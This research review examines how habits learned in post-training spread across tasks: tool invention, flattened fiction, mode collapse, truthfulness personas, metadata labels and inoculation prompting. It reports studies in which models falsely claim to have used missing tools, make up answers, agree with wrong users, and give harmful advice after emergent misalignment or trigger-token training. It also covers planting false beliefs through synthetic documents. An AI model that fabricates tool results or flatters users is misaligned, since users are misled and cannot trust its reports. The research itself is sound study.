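Plain averaging did badly in both comparisons, possibly because of the sparse changes Ding and colleagues found. If specialists mostly change different neurons, averaging shrinks most of the useful changes, while task arithmetic can keep them close to full size. That would also explain why good merging methods come so close to distillation on reasoning tasks. These methods look less dependable when one of the tasks is creative writing, given how badly TIES-Merging did on writing in Li and colleagues' experiment. Neither comparison of distillation with merging included such a task, so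 the two haven't been compared where distillation might be most worth the extra computation.

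## Do standards learned on one kind of task spill over to others?

In *spillover*, a model keeps the skill a task requires but applies a standard or habit from another kind of task, whereas interference lowers its score on the task. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) describes a small case of spillover. Jo trained a model with 1 billion parameters on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where a good answer is a word or two. The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge went up. But when Jo asked for a short story, the model broke off early about one time in three, and its jokes stopped before the punchline ("Why did the scarecrow win an award?"). Jo read the outputs informally and used a single small model, so this is an illustration rather than a measurement.

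Evidence of spillover has to show which habit carried over and that the model kept its other abilities. A worse story isn't enough, because the model may have become a worse writer in general.

### From arithmetic to invented tools

Many language models can use software tools by writing a request, which a program runs before returning the result to the model. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when the tool they need isn't available. For each of 296 tools, they wrote two requests that no model could fulfil without it. In one test, the user names the tool but the model has no tools. In the other, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response is to say that the tool is missing. A second language model counted a response as an invention if it used a tool that wasn't there, misused the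 irrelevant one, or made up an answer.

A user asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to look up a restaurant's address with a tool it didn't have. The model claimed to have used the tool and gave a made-up address that would suit a children's story, "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

Yin and colleagues then used GRPO to train this model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that involve no tools. As its arithmetic improved, it made more things up on both tests. They plot this increase but don't state its size. The omission matters because this is their only result in which the model trained on one kind of task and failed on a clearly different kind.

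They give figures for training on artificial tool-use problems in which the necessary tools were always available. One version of the model had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool, and the other called tools directly.

| Model | Invents when it has no tool | Invents when it has an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool-use problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
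| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The model that reasoned first became much worse at detecting that it had no tools, but it did not become worse in general. Its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5, and its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8.

Yin and colleagues also compared eight pairs of existing models, and the model with more reasoning invented more in every pair. Some pairs differ in more than reasoning. With no tool, the rate was 34.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 74.3% for a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but DeepSeek built the second model from a mathematics model. The best-controlled pairs are Qwen3 models whose reasoning a user can switch on or off without changing any parameters. With an irrelevant tool, switching it on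 raised the rate from 36.2% to 56.8% in the 8-billion-parameter model, but only from 46.6% to 50.7% in the 32-billion-parameter model. With no tool, the smaller model's rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of four requests.

#### Is the reward to blame?

One explanation is that the reward encourages the model to answer confidently. As in the earlier experiment on searching Wikipedia, rewarding only right answers gives the model no reason to admit ignorance. In a GRPO group with at least one right answer, "I can't tell" gets the same negative advantage as a wrong number. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) argues that a model trained this way learns to answer every time, even when it should decline. GSM8K may also teach this habit more simply, because all its problems have answers and declining is never correct during training.

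The results in the table suggest that the reward alone isn't to blame. Both versions had the same reward and the same problems, but the rate with no tool rose by 6.6 points without reasoning and 55.4 points with it. Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the factor most closely associated with invention. However, the version without reasoning also learned much less, with its reward rising by 0.06 compared with 0.23 for the other. For each 0.01 of extra reward, the rate rose by about 1.1 points without reasoning and 2.4 points with it. The rise is still about twice as large with reasoning, but there is no reason to expect invention to increase in proportion to reward. A fairer comparison would use the reasoning version when its reward reached 0.28. Yin and colleagues could have done this because they saved a copy of the model every 100 steps.

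A researcher could test the reward's effect directly by leaving a necessary number out of some arithmetic problems, giving the model credit for pointing this out, and checking whether it then invents fewer tools. Yin and colleagues didn't do this, and Ravikumar offers an argument rather than an experiment. The researchers in the Wikipedia experiment rewarded refusals but didn't test whether the effect carried over to other tasks. The reward is a plausible cause of the spillover, but the evidence isn't enough to separate its effect from that of the reasoning or the lack of unanswerable problems.

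Yin and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity before and after arithmetic training, using a measure that equals 1 when the two patterns match. Similarity stayed above 0.9 for arithmetic problems but fell below 0.75 in some layers for requests that needed tools. This suggests that arithmetic training disturbed how the model processes such requests. But the amount of disturbance is evidently a poor guide to how often a model invents tools. After training on tool use, similarity fell only to about 0.87 for both tool and arithmetic problems, yet that model invented tools almost every time.

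Yin and colleagues repaired part of the damage by training the model further with DPO, using pairs in which the preferred response admitted that a tool was missing or, when the tool was available, used it properly. The rate of invention with no tool available fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, which undid 62% of the earlier rise. The reward also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34, which gave up 48% of the earlier gain. A single run of one method can't establish their claim that this trade-off is unavoidable.

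### From assistant training to fiction

Fiction has the opposite problem, since a story needs invention and surprise, but developers train assistants to be clear and dependable. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed the model OLMo 32B through four stages: the pretrained base model, supervised training on example answers, preference training with DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiers. At each stage the model continued the same human stories, and the researchers compared its continuations with the real endings. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish.

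They measured theme by how far the meaning moves from one sentence to the next. A writer who dwells on a scene and then changes the subject makes several small jumps and then a large one. Unevenness in the table below is the standard deviation of these jumps divided by their average. For style, a separate network converted each text into numbers that reflect how it is written rather than what it is about. The figures are for *The New Yorker*.

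| Writer | Unevenness of theme | Distance from human style | Variance of style between stories (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.105 | – | 1.00 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.25 | 6.03 |
| After supervised training | 0.089 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| After preference training | 0.081 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| After training with verifiers | 0.081 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Supervised training accounts for most of the fall in variance between stories. Part of this fall may come from the prompt, because the base model was given only the text to continue, while the later versions also received a chat instruction to continue it. Preference training had a clearer effect on the variance among the five continuations the model wrote for each opening. That variance was 0.83 times the base model's after supervised training and about 0.4 times after preference training. Both stages also made the theme more even.

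Training with verifiers barely changed the themes or style of the model's fiction. If the standards of mathematics and programming had spilled over into fiction, the effect should have appeared at this stage. In this model, at least, the flattening came from training it as an assistant.

The best evidence that one standard replaced several comes from comparing the three sources. Human stories in *The New Yorker* differ greatly in style from those on StoryStar, and the largest distance between any two sources was 0.61. The final model continued stories from all three sources in much the same style, and the largest distance between its sets of continuations was 0.01. The model was given 40% to 90% of each story, which was plenty of evidence of the author's style.

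Li and colleagues also had a classifier label the emotion in each sentence, and here their interpretation goes further than their figures.

| Share of sentences (*The New Yorker*) | Base model | Human authors | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 47% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 33% | 21% | 13% |
| Neutral | 13% | 29% | 45% |

They write that the final model is farther from human authors than the base model was, on the muted side. The final model is muted, but it is closer to the human share of conflict, missing it by 12.5 points while the base model misses it by 27. It is also closer for surprise and curiosity, and the two models are equally far off for neutral sentences. The same holds for three other model families. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up 55–68% of the base models' sentences, 33–39% of the assistants' and 41% of human authors'. On this measure,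 assistant training overcorrects the base models' melodrama, which is a milder criticism than saying it flattens their writing.

No readers judged the continuations, so it is unclear whether a more even theme makes a story duller. Li and colleagues also can't tell which part of the assistant training caused the change. The example answers may contain too much explanatory prose, or the people who compared answers may have preferred conventional ones.

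### Why variety is a special case

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues collected open-ended requests from real users and found that a model tends to repeat itself and that models from different developers give strikingly similar answers. They also asked 25 people to judge each example. Scores from reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less well when the answers were of comparable quality but people's preferences differed. Such a grader ranks answers even when people don't agree on a ranking, and training can then amplify the grader's ranking.

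But even a perfect grader would have a problem with variety. No single metaphor is varied, only a collection of them. Suppose a user asks for a metaphor about time, and "time is a river" and "time is a thief" are equally good. A policy that chooses the river with probability x earns on average

x · r(river) + (1 − x) · r(thief)

If the rewards are equal, every x earns the same, including x = 1. If they differ, the policy earns most by always giving the better-paid answer. No choice of the two rewards makes an even split the only optimum, because the average reward is a straight line in x. By contrast, the probability that two independent answers match is

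x² + (1 − x)²

which is lowest at x = ½. A grader can measure this only by looking at two or more answers together.

The penalty for drifting from the reference model selects a single mix of answers, but that mix may not be varied. Answers with equal rewards keep the reference model's ratio, so the optimal policy chooses the river 90% of the time if the reference model does. The developer could make the two metaphors equally likely by adding β · log 9 to the thief's reward, or about 0.09 at β = 0.04. But that bonus would reward the thief for being rare in the reference model rather than for being a better metaphor. In their ICLR 2026 paper on mode collapse (the concentration of a model's answers on a few types), GX-Chen and colleagues also found that common choices of reward and penalty lead to concentrated answers in whichever direction the divergence between the two models is measured,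 so mode collapse can occur even when training reaches its optimum.

A more direct solution is to put the desired mix into the objective. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, do this for points of view, but the mathematics applies equally to metaphors. The developer specifies a target distribution q over types of answer, and training subtracts κ · KL(p ‖ q) from the usual objective, where p is the policy's own distribution over those types and κ sets the strength of the new penalty. If p₀ is the distribution that the reward and the old penalty would produce without it, the optimum satisfies

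p ∝ p₀^(β/(β+κ)) · q^(κ/(β+κ))

If p₀ gives rivers a probability of 90%, the target is 50% and κ equals β, the policy chooses a river 75% of the time. The relative probabilities of the answers about rivers don't change, so the developer can ask for more variety without changing which river metaphors the model produces most often.

In practice, a language model sorts a batch of answers by type, and the penalty applies to the whole batch. Dierking and colleagues pool answers to many prompts, partly because estimating p separately for each prompt would take too many samples. In two preliminary tests, their method moved the mix of views on one question closer to its target while training still raised the reward on another.

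### Can training on human examples restore variety?

Supervised training doesn't have the same difficulty with variety, although it also learns from one answer at a time. It minimises the average of −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability the model gives to each human answer y. If 60% of people write about rivers and 40% about thieves, the average is lowest when the model writes about them in the same proportions. Always writing about rivers would mean giving answers about thieves a probability of zero, which would make the loss infinite.

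Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, examined how well this works with limited data. They compare the probability C that two independent answers to the same prompt match, for the model and for the people it should imitate. They prove that

|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

so a model that fits the human distribution closely must also have roughly the human amount of variety. The converse is false. If 70% of people say yes and 30% no, a model with the proportions reversed has the same C.

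Four small instruction-trained models answered questions from three large opinion surveys. For three of them, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. After training on about 3,000 human responses, the typical ratio between these match rates was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. The fourth model's ratio started near 1, rose to as much as 2.22 after a little training, and returned to near 1 with more.

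Skobelev and colleagues measured how similar programs were in structure when models solved programming problems. Two models began with less variety than human programmers and two with more, and training on human programs moved all four towards the human level. A lack of variety is therefore not an inevitable result of training a language model. But they didn't test fiction or reinforcement learning, and a developer who wants better stories than most people write may not want to copy the human distribution.

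### Does the sameness begin in pretraining?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that assistant training mostly reveals a sameness that pretraining has already produced. They gave 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* to four models after each stage of assistant training and sampled 50 answers per request. The answers were already very similar after supervised training, before any training on preferences or rewards, and later stages made them only slightly more similar. Largely the same requests got the most uniform answers at each stage.

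They then tried to change which metaphors the model used most. Starting from the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, they trained it on about a thousand general examples, including 30 metaphors on unrelated topics. For most of five test topics, the resulting model clearly favoured certain images, such as a river for time. Next they added one example per topic and trained the model again. The image in the example appeared in 48–92% of later answers when it was already the model's most common one, but in 1–12% when it was the sixth most common. An example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model kept comparing time to a river.

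Fortier and colleagues conclude that supervised training can amplify a model's favourite image but not introduce a new one. Their results contradict the strong form of this claim, since five to seven copies of the sandwich example were enough to teach it. A real training set may contain thousands of examples with the same habits of style. The experiment does show that very little training is enough to amplify an image the model already favours.

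They also found the favourites in base models with no assistant training. With a plain prompt, Llama's metaphors for time were varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% were rivers. OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of their answers.

This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that the base model's style varied six times as much as human authors' did. A base model can write in many styles, including the predictable style of a helpful assistant, and a few words are enough to elicit that one. Assistant training makes it the default. On this account, the clichés come from pretraining, and the spillover is the use of them where the reader wanted something else. However, the evidence for metaphors covers only five topics, and the preference stage had a much larger effect on the stories in Li and colleagues'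 study than on these short answers.

### Can the right context bring a lost standard back?

Dierking and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish two kinds of spillover, which they call *default collapse* and *loss of steerability*. In default collapse, only the model's default behavior changes, so a user can correct it by asking for something else. After a loss of steerability, the model can't apply the other standard even when asked.

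One study used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each expressing one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six differences, it trained two copies of a model, one towards each side. It then tested each copy on new dilemmas, with a neutral prompt and with instructions to answer from each side. A dilemma counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.

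With supervised training, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 all soon chose the trained side on nearly every neutral prompt. At first they could often still take the other side on request, but they became less able to as training continued. DPO and reinforcement learning produced the same two effects, and a weaker penalty for drifting made both worse. The changes also appeared in areas of life the training had left out, so the models had learned a general leaning rather than a set of answers.

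Steering could fail because a model no longer recognised which answer expressed the requested view, or because it recognised that answer but chose the other one. To tell these apart, Dierking and colleagues showed the models the same dilemmas and asked only which answer matched a description of one side. Recognition declined along with steerability, and the models also failed at recognition on most of the dilemmas where steering failed.

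They then briefly trained the Llama models that could no longer be steered on these recognition questions. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on new dilemmas, while the models mostly kept their trained default. Such brief training could hardly have taught the models collectivism from scratch, so the knowledge must have survived in some form. But the recognition questions are worded like the steering instructions, and the extra training may have mainly taught the models to use that part of the prompt again. Some models that failed the multiple-choice test could also still argue for the other side in free-form answers, so multiple-choice questions may overstate the loss.

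The experiment deliberately trained each model in one direction and concerned values rather than kinds of text. Yin and colleagues tried a similar correction by telling their reasoning model not to use any tool it hadn't been given. When no tool was available, the rate at which it invented one fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%. That looks like a loss of steerability, although they didn't report how well the original model obeyed the same instruction. DPO lowered the rate much further, so at least some of the ability was recoverable.

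For fiction, it is still unclear whether assistant training removes a model's sense of style or only keeps the model from using it. An unfinished *New Yorker* story strongly suggests a style, and Li and colleagues' final model made little use of that hint, but the researchers didn't explicitly ask for abrupt changes of subject or a less even voice. Dierking and colleagues' recognition test would be easy to adapt by showing the final model two continuations of the same story and asking which one the original author wrote. If the model usually chose correctly but still wrote flat endings, its ability to recognize style would have survived the assistant training, and brief training like that given to the Llama models might be enough to bring the style back.

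## How does the model learn which standard applies?

Nobody labels the standard of a text during pretraining. A page of vaccine advice, for example, carries no mark to show whether its author checked the facts. But the next word depends on what kind of text it is, so pretraining favours networks that pick up cues to the kind of text in the first few sentences and use them to predict the rest.

### Truthful authors as a group

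*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) proposes that models learn to separate true text from false by modeling types of author. Authors on the internet, from health agencies to conspiracy sites, differ in how often they are right, and none is right about everything. If the reliable ones also have other features in common, such as writing formally and agreeing on certain facts, a model can represent them as one type of author, a *persona*. It can then infer the persona from the context and continue the text as that type of author would, even on a topic where false claims outnumber true ones.

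The researchers tested this on Alpaca, an early chat model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity, could predict from the question alone whether the model's answer would be true. It did better than chance but not very well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances two kinds of error) of about 65%. The researchers then trained the model on answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts.

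| Training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |

Training on true answers nearly doubled the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA. Training on ordinary trivia didn't raise it, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain. The effect was much weaker on a second collection of misconceptions, where training on true answers raised the score by 5 points and training on false answers lowered it by 23, with a margin of error of about 10 on each figure. Joshi and colleagues also concede that many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, and a model could improve by learning to contradict the question. The evidence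 is therefore stronger for a general habit of falsehood than for a general habit of truth.

One experiment tested whether the grouping of authors matters by training a tiny network from scratch on equations that each began with an author's name. Every operator had two readings, and one of them, chosen at random, counted as true. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 (addition) or 1 (subtraction). In one version of the data, authors A and B used the true reading at least 80% of the time for every operator, and C and D used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each author was reliable on different operators, so there was no group of reliable authors. In the first version, a probe could predict whether the network's answer would be true, but this was harder in the second. The network also extended a new author's reliability to operators on which it had never seen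 that author, but it did so consistently only in the first version.

Because the readings were drawn at random, nothing about arithmetic favoured the "true" one. The network can only have learned which authors agree with one another, and the unreliable authors formed a group just as the reliable ones did. The persona hypothesis can explain how a model distinguishes types of author, but not how it would identify which type is right. Distinguishing types may be enough for choosing between standards, since novelists and encyclopedists are also types of author, but these experiments didn't include fiction.

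### Trust in sources that proved useful

How much a model learns from a claim might also depend on the claim's source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by giving famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions linking aliases to people and on questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did for a living. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which stood for its source. Definitions from one source always matched the answers, while those from the other never did.

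In a second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases from both sources, with no questions to show which were correct. It later answered questions about the new aliases better when the reliable source had defined them. The training loss was essentially the same for both sources, so the model had learned to predict both sets of definitions about equally well. Its earlier training had led it to make more use of the definitions from the reliable source.

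The effect was small. It first became noticeable in a model with 1 billion parameters, grew with model size, and disappeared in most tests if the person's name came before the alias. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, definitions from a third source that was new to the model worked even better than those from the reliable source. They can't explain this, but the model may have learned to discount the unreliable source rather than to trust the reliable one.

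In both of these studies, the model finds the cues on its own. In most later work, researchers add the cue to the text themselves, which lets them measure its effect.

### Web addresses as labels

Explicit labels are older than either study. CTRL, a 2019 language model, learned from text that began with *control codes*, and a user could choose a style by starting the prompt with the matching code. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used web addresses as labels, which most web text already has. They put a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document and trained the model to predict the document but not the address. For the last 10% of training, they left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them.

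A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten tests. Standard training reached 55.7 on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so training with addresses took a third less text to reach the same score. Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each kind. Seven of the ten scores rose and three fell, and OpenBookQA alone accounted for about half of the net gain. The model with addresses was no better at predicting ordinary text.

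The addresses also worked as cues after training. On a common-sense test without worked examples, the model scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 when the question followed a trivia site's address, and 53.6 when it followed the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting with Wikipedia's address made the model less likely to produce toxic text. Invented addresses such as "factquizmaster.com" also improved results, so the model could apparently use the words in an address it had never seen. The words matter less during training, where scrambled addresses also worked. This suggests that the main benefit comes from showing the model which documents belong together.

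The final stage without addresses was essential because an ordinary user wouldn't supply them, and a model trained with addresses throughout came to depend on them. When tested without addresses, that model scored 28.8 on a set of hard science questions, compared with 42.7 for standard training.

### When labels make inference worse

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, examined this dependence with artificial languages whose rules they knew. Each grammar builds sequences in five steps and uses one of two sets of rules at each step, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. Full labels list the choice at every step, while partial labels list only the first one or three. During training, half the sequences had labels and the other half had blanks instead. The researchers gave each model the beginnings of unlabelled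 sequences and measured how often it continued them grammatically.

| Choices named in the training labels | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Given five tokens, the model trained without labels usually continued correctly, while the models trained with detailed labels almost always failed. By 25 tokens the difference had disappeared, and partial labels helped slightly. After five tokens, a linear probe could partly recover the grammar from the activity of the model trained without labels, but it did no better than chance on the models whose labels named three or five choices, which suggests that those models had not learned to infer the grammar from so little text.

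The average loss on unlabelled text was nearly the same for all four models. Most tokens in a sequence come after the grammar is clear, so a failure at the beginning probably has little effect on the average, and a developer who watched only the average loss would miss it.

Prompt length matters for interpreting the savings from web addresses, because Gao and colleagues put five worked examples in each prompt for their main comparison. If web text behaves like the artificial languages, labels should do no harm with prompts that long. But a user who types "Tell me about the moon" supplies only about five tokens. Any harm from labels may be less severe in practice than in the artificial languages, since Higuchi and colleagues mixed labelled and unlabelled sequences throughout training and had no final stage without labels. Their result still shows that a model can have the right standard available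 and fail to select it when the prompt is short.

### Real and invented things

False text written in a factual style presents another problem, because its cues point to the wrong standard. Researchers sometimes create such text deliberately to study how a model behaves under a false belief. They train the model on synthetic news articles and textbook passages that treat a false fact as established. One false fact in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) is that the *Titanic* sank near Hawaii in 1925 after hitting a whale.

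The usual method trains a separate model for each false fact. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained a single model, based on Qwen3-8B, on documents about roughly a thousand facts. They put the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. A user can then put a new fact in the tag, and the model will often behave as if the fact were true. They also tested whether either method had damaged the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. They gave the models sentences such as "Is orrenite real or fictional? It is" and measured how much probability they gave to "real" rather than "fictional" as the next word. Orrenite is an invented mineral, which they paired with a real one, olivine. *Separation* is the average probability of "real" for 24 real things minus the average for 24 invented ones.

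| Model | Probability of "real" for real things | Probability of "real" for invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained with facts in a tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The whole loss comes from the models accepting invented things as real, not from rejecting real ones. Most of these inventions were unrelated to the false facts the models were trained on, so documents that present one untrue thing as fact evidently made the models more likely to accept others. Separation fell much less for famous fictional places and characters such as Hogwarts and Darth Vader, from 0.992 to 0.925 with one false fact and to 0.985 with the tag.

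The tag protected the distinction, but how much is uncertain. With only 24 pairs, the tagged model's 95% interval, 0.755 to 0.916, overlaps the original model's, so its decline from the original could be due to chance. The interval for the models with one false fact, 0.534 to 0.705, overlaps neither. The tagged model's training data also included ordinary instructions with answers from the original model, and these may have helped as much as the tag did.

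Another experiment supports that suspicion. When Sutradhar and Roger left those instructions out and trained only on tagged documents, the model's best belief score was 0.57 with the false fact in the tag, but it also scored at least 0.56 with no tag. Every training example had included the tag, so nothing in the data showed that the facts applied only when it was there. They fixed this by adding examples in which the model answered normally when given no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant fact.

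### Labels added after pretraining

The domain labels that route a prompt to a verifier or a teacher never reach the model being trained. Other methods include labels in the model's input during post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

#### Tags that the model writes for itself

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, use labels to keep assistant training from making stories alike. During pretraining, they insert short tags before each passage that describe its content, such as its topic, location and characters. The model learns to predict the tags as well as the text. During supervised training, each example answer also has tags in front, but the tags don't count towards the loss, so this stage gives the model no direct training in which tags to choose. A user's prompt then leads the model to write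 some tags first and an answer to match them. The aim is to produce an answer y to a prompt p with probability

P(y|p) = Σ_z R(z|p) · Q(y|p, z)

where z stands for the tags, R is the pretrained model's distribution over them, and Q is the assistant's way of answering once the tags are fixed. Ordinary supervised training changes both R and Q, although the developer may want to change only Q.

The researchers measured variety in stories by labelling eight attributes of each story, such as genre and location, and calculating the entropy of the labels. Higher entropy means more variety.

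| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no assistant training | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary supervised training | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Training with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Training with tags, but none written before the answer | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

Springer and colleagues emphasise that the largest model recovered about 85% of the lost variety, while the smaller ones recovered 73% and 56%. Average scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within about 1.5 points of those from ordinary training. Both halves of the method are necessary. Without written tags, the variety disappeared again, and adding tags only after ordinary pretraining left variety close to the level of ordinary supervised training.

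This remedy for default collapse doesn't require the user to ask for something unusual, because the model generates its own cue. However, the developer has to annotate the pretraining data, so the method can't repair an existing model. The experiments also cover only supervised training, and reinforcement learning could still favour some tags over others.

#### Labels that describe the evaluator

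When judges have different standards, a developer can record each judge's standard and show it to the model. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) also asked the model to meet a standard that no judge in training had. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on political articles with four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and named the slant in each prompt. Then they prompted it with the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training. Its answers to paired requests from opposite sides were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels.

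The original model, before training on any slanted articles, scored 82.0%. The labels therefore limited the damage from bad data but didn't improve on the original model, although that model refused more often. The results were judged by a language model closely related to the one that wrote the training articles, and Harris and colleagues treat them as an indication rather than a precise measurement.

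The second experiment used reinforcement learning on simple sums, with the model judging whether a user's proposed answer is correct. A label describes how easily the evaluator is swayed, using a score s that ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. When the user is wrong, the model gets a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing. If s is spread evenly over that range, the two responses get the same average reward, so a model that can't see the label loses nothing by always agreeing. Seeing the label lets the model learn to disagree when s is below 1.

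The researchers tested the models with a label for an evaluator that can't be swayed at all. Models trained with correct labels falsely agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels. Three of the nine labelled runs failed to learn the distinction, so the 21.6% average combines clear successes and failures. No training label went below 0.5, but every label between 0.5 and 1 had already rewarded honest disagreement, so the request was only partly new.

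#### Labels that keep a habit from spreading

A label can also keep a habit out of the model's default behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), the label is an instruction to show the unwanted habit, which the developer includes during training and then removes. The researchers rewrote answers to arithmetic problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers used both Spanish and capitals everywhere. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the model answered later prompts in English, though still often in capitals. An instruction to use capitals instead had the reverse effect, and the model kept the Spanish.

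The method also works when the two habits occur in separate examples, as standards for different kinds of text usually do. Tan and colleagues trained a model on a dataset in which half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and put the instruction only before the Spanish answers. The model then answered new prompts in French.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the habit unsurprising, so training pushes the model less to change its general behavior. In supervised training, the push on the score of the correct next token is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. For example, suppose an instruction to speak Spanish raises p for a Spanish word from 1% to 95%. The push then falls from 0.99 to 0.05. In one experiment that fits this explanation, an instruction that relied on an invented association between a name and a habit worked only after the model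 had learned the association.

### Boundaries that leak

Inoculated models can still show the habit when nobody asks for it. Tan and colleagues applied their inoculation method to training on insecure code, which tends to make a model behave badly in other areas too, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The inoculated model behaved well under ordinary prompts, but some prompts still triggered the bad behaviour, including ones that neither appeared in training nor asked for it directly.

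One possible cause is that an instruction in ordinary words overlaps with many other prompts. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid this by inventing a token with no prior meaning. Before post-training, they gave a 120-billion-parameter model documents explaining that AI systems misbehave in the context marked by this token and behave normally elsewhere. They then trained the model on harmful advice with the token in the prompt. The model gave harmful advice 21% of the time when tested without the token, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but without the documents.

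But prompts similar in meaning to the training prompts raised the rate of misbehaviour even when the token was absent. The method was also less effective against harmful advice than an ordinary inoculation prompt, and its benefits did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. A token with no prior meaning evidently doesn't create a sharp boundary, perhaps because the model also learns from the words around it.

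*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every training example carries the instruction, the model never sees how to behave without it. Documents that all had a false fact in a tag had the same problem. The researchers set aside 5% of the examples, which showed the desired habit without the unwanted one, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. These examples appeared under many different prompts, none of which asked for the unwanted habit, while the rest kept the usual instruction.

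In all six of their tests, the unwanted habit leaked less than with ordinary inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the desired habit. Leakage also fell with types of prompt that the training had not included. The clean examples have to be selected strictly, because flawed examples among them increased leakage substantially, while clean examples left among the flawed ones did little harm. Some leakage remained, and the models still showed the unwanted habit when asked for it directly.

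That last result is a weakness when the subject is harmful advice, but it would be the goal for fiction, since a developer wants the model to invent things when asked to, but not in an encyclopedia answer. These experiments dealt with languages, writing styles and harmful habits. They leave open whether putting an instruction such as "invent freely" before every training story would keep invention out of factual answers, and how many factual examples without that instruction a developer would need.

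### Written specifications

Developers also set out in public documents which standard should apply. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic applies its honesty rules to *sincere assertions*, in which the model claims in its own voice that something is true. Arguing a side, persuasive writing and role-play that the user has set up don't count as lying. Statements made in these ways are often called *performative*, because writer and reader both understand that they don't express the writer's own view. In its Model Spec, which it has revised several times since 2024, OpenAI asks its models to take an objective point of view by default and to be able to present views from across the range of opinion when a user asks.

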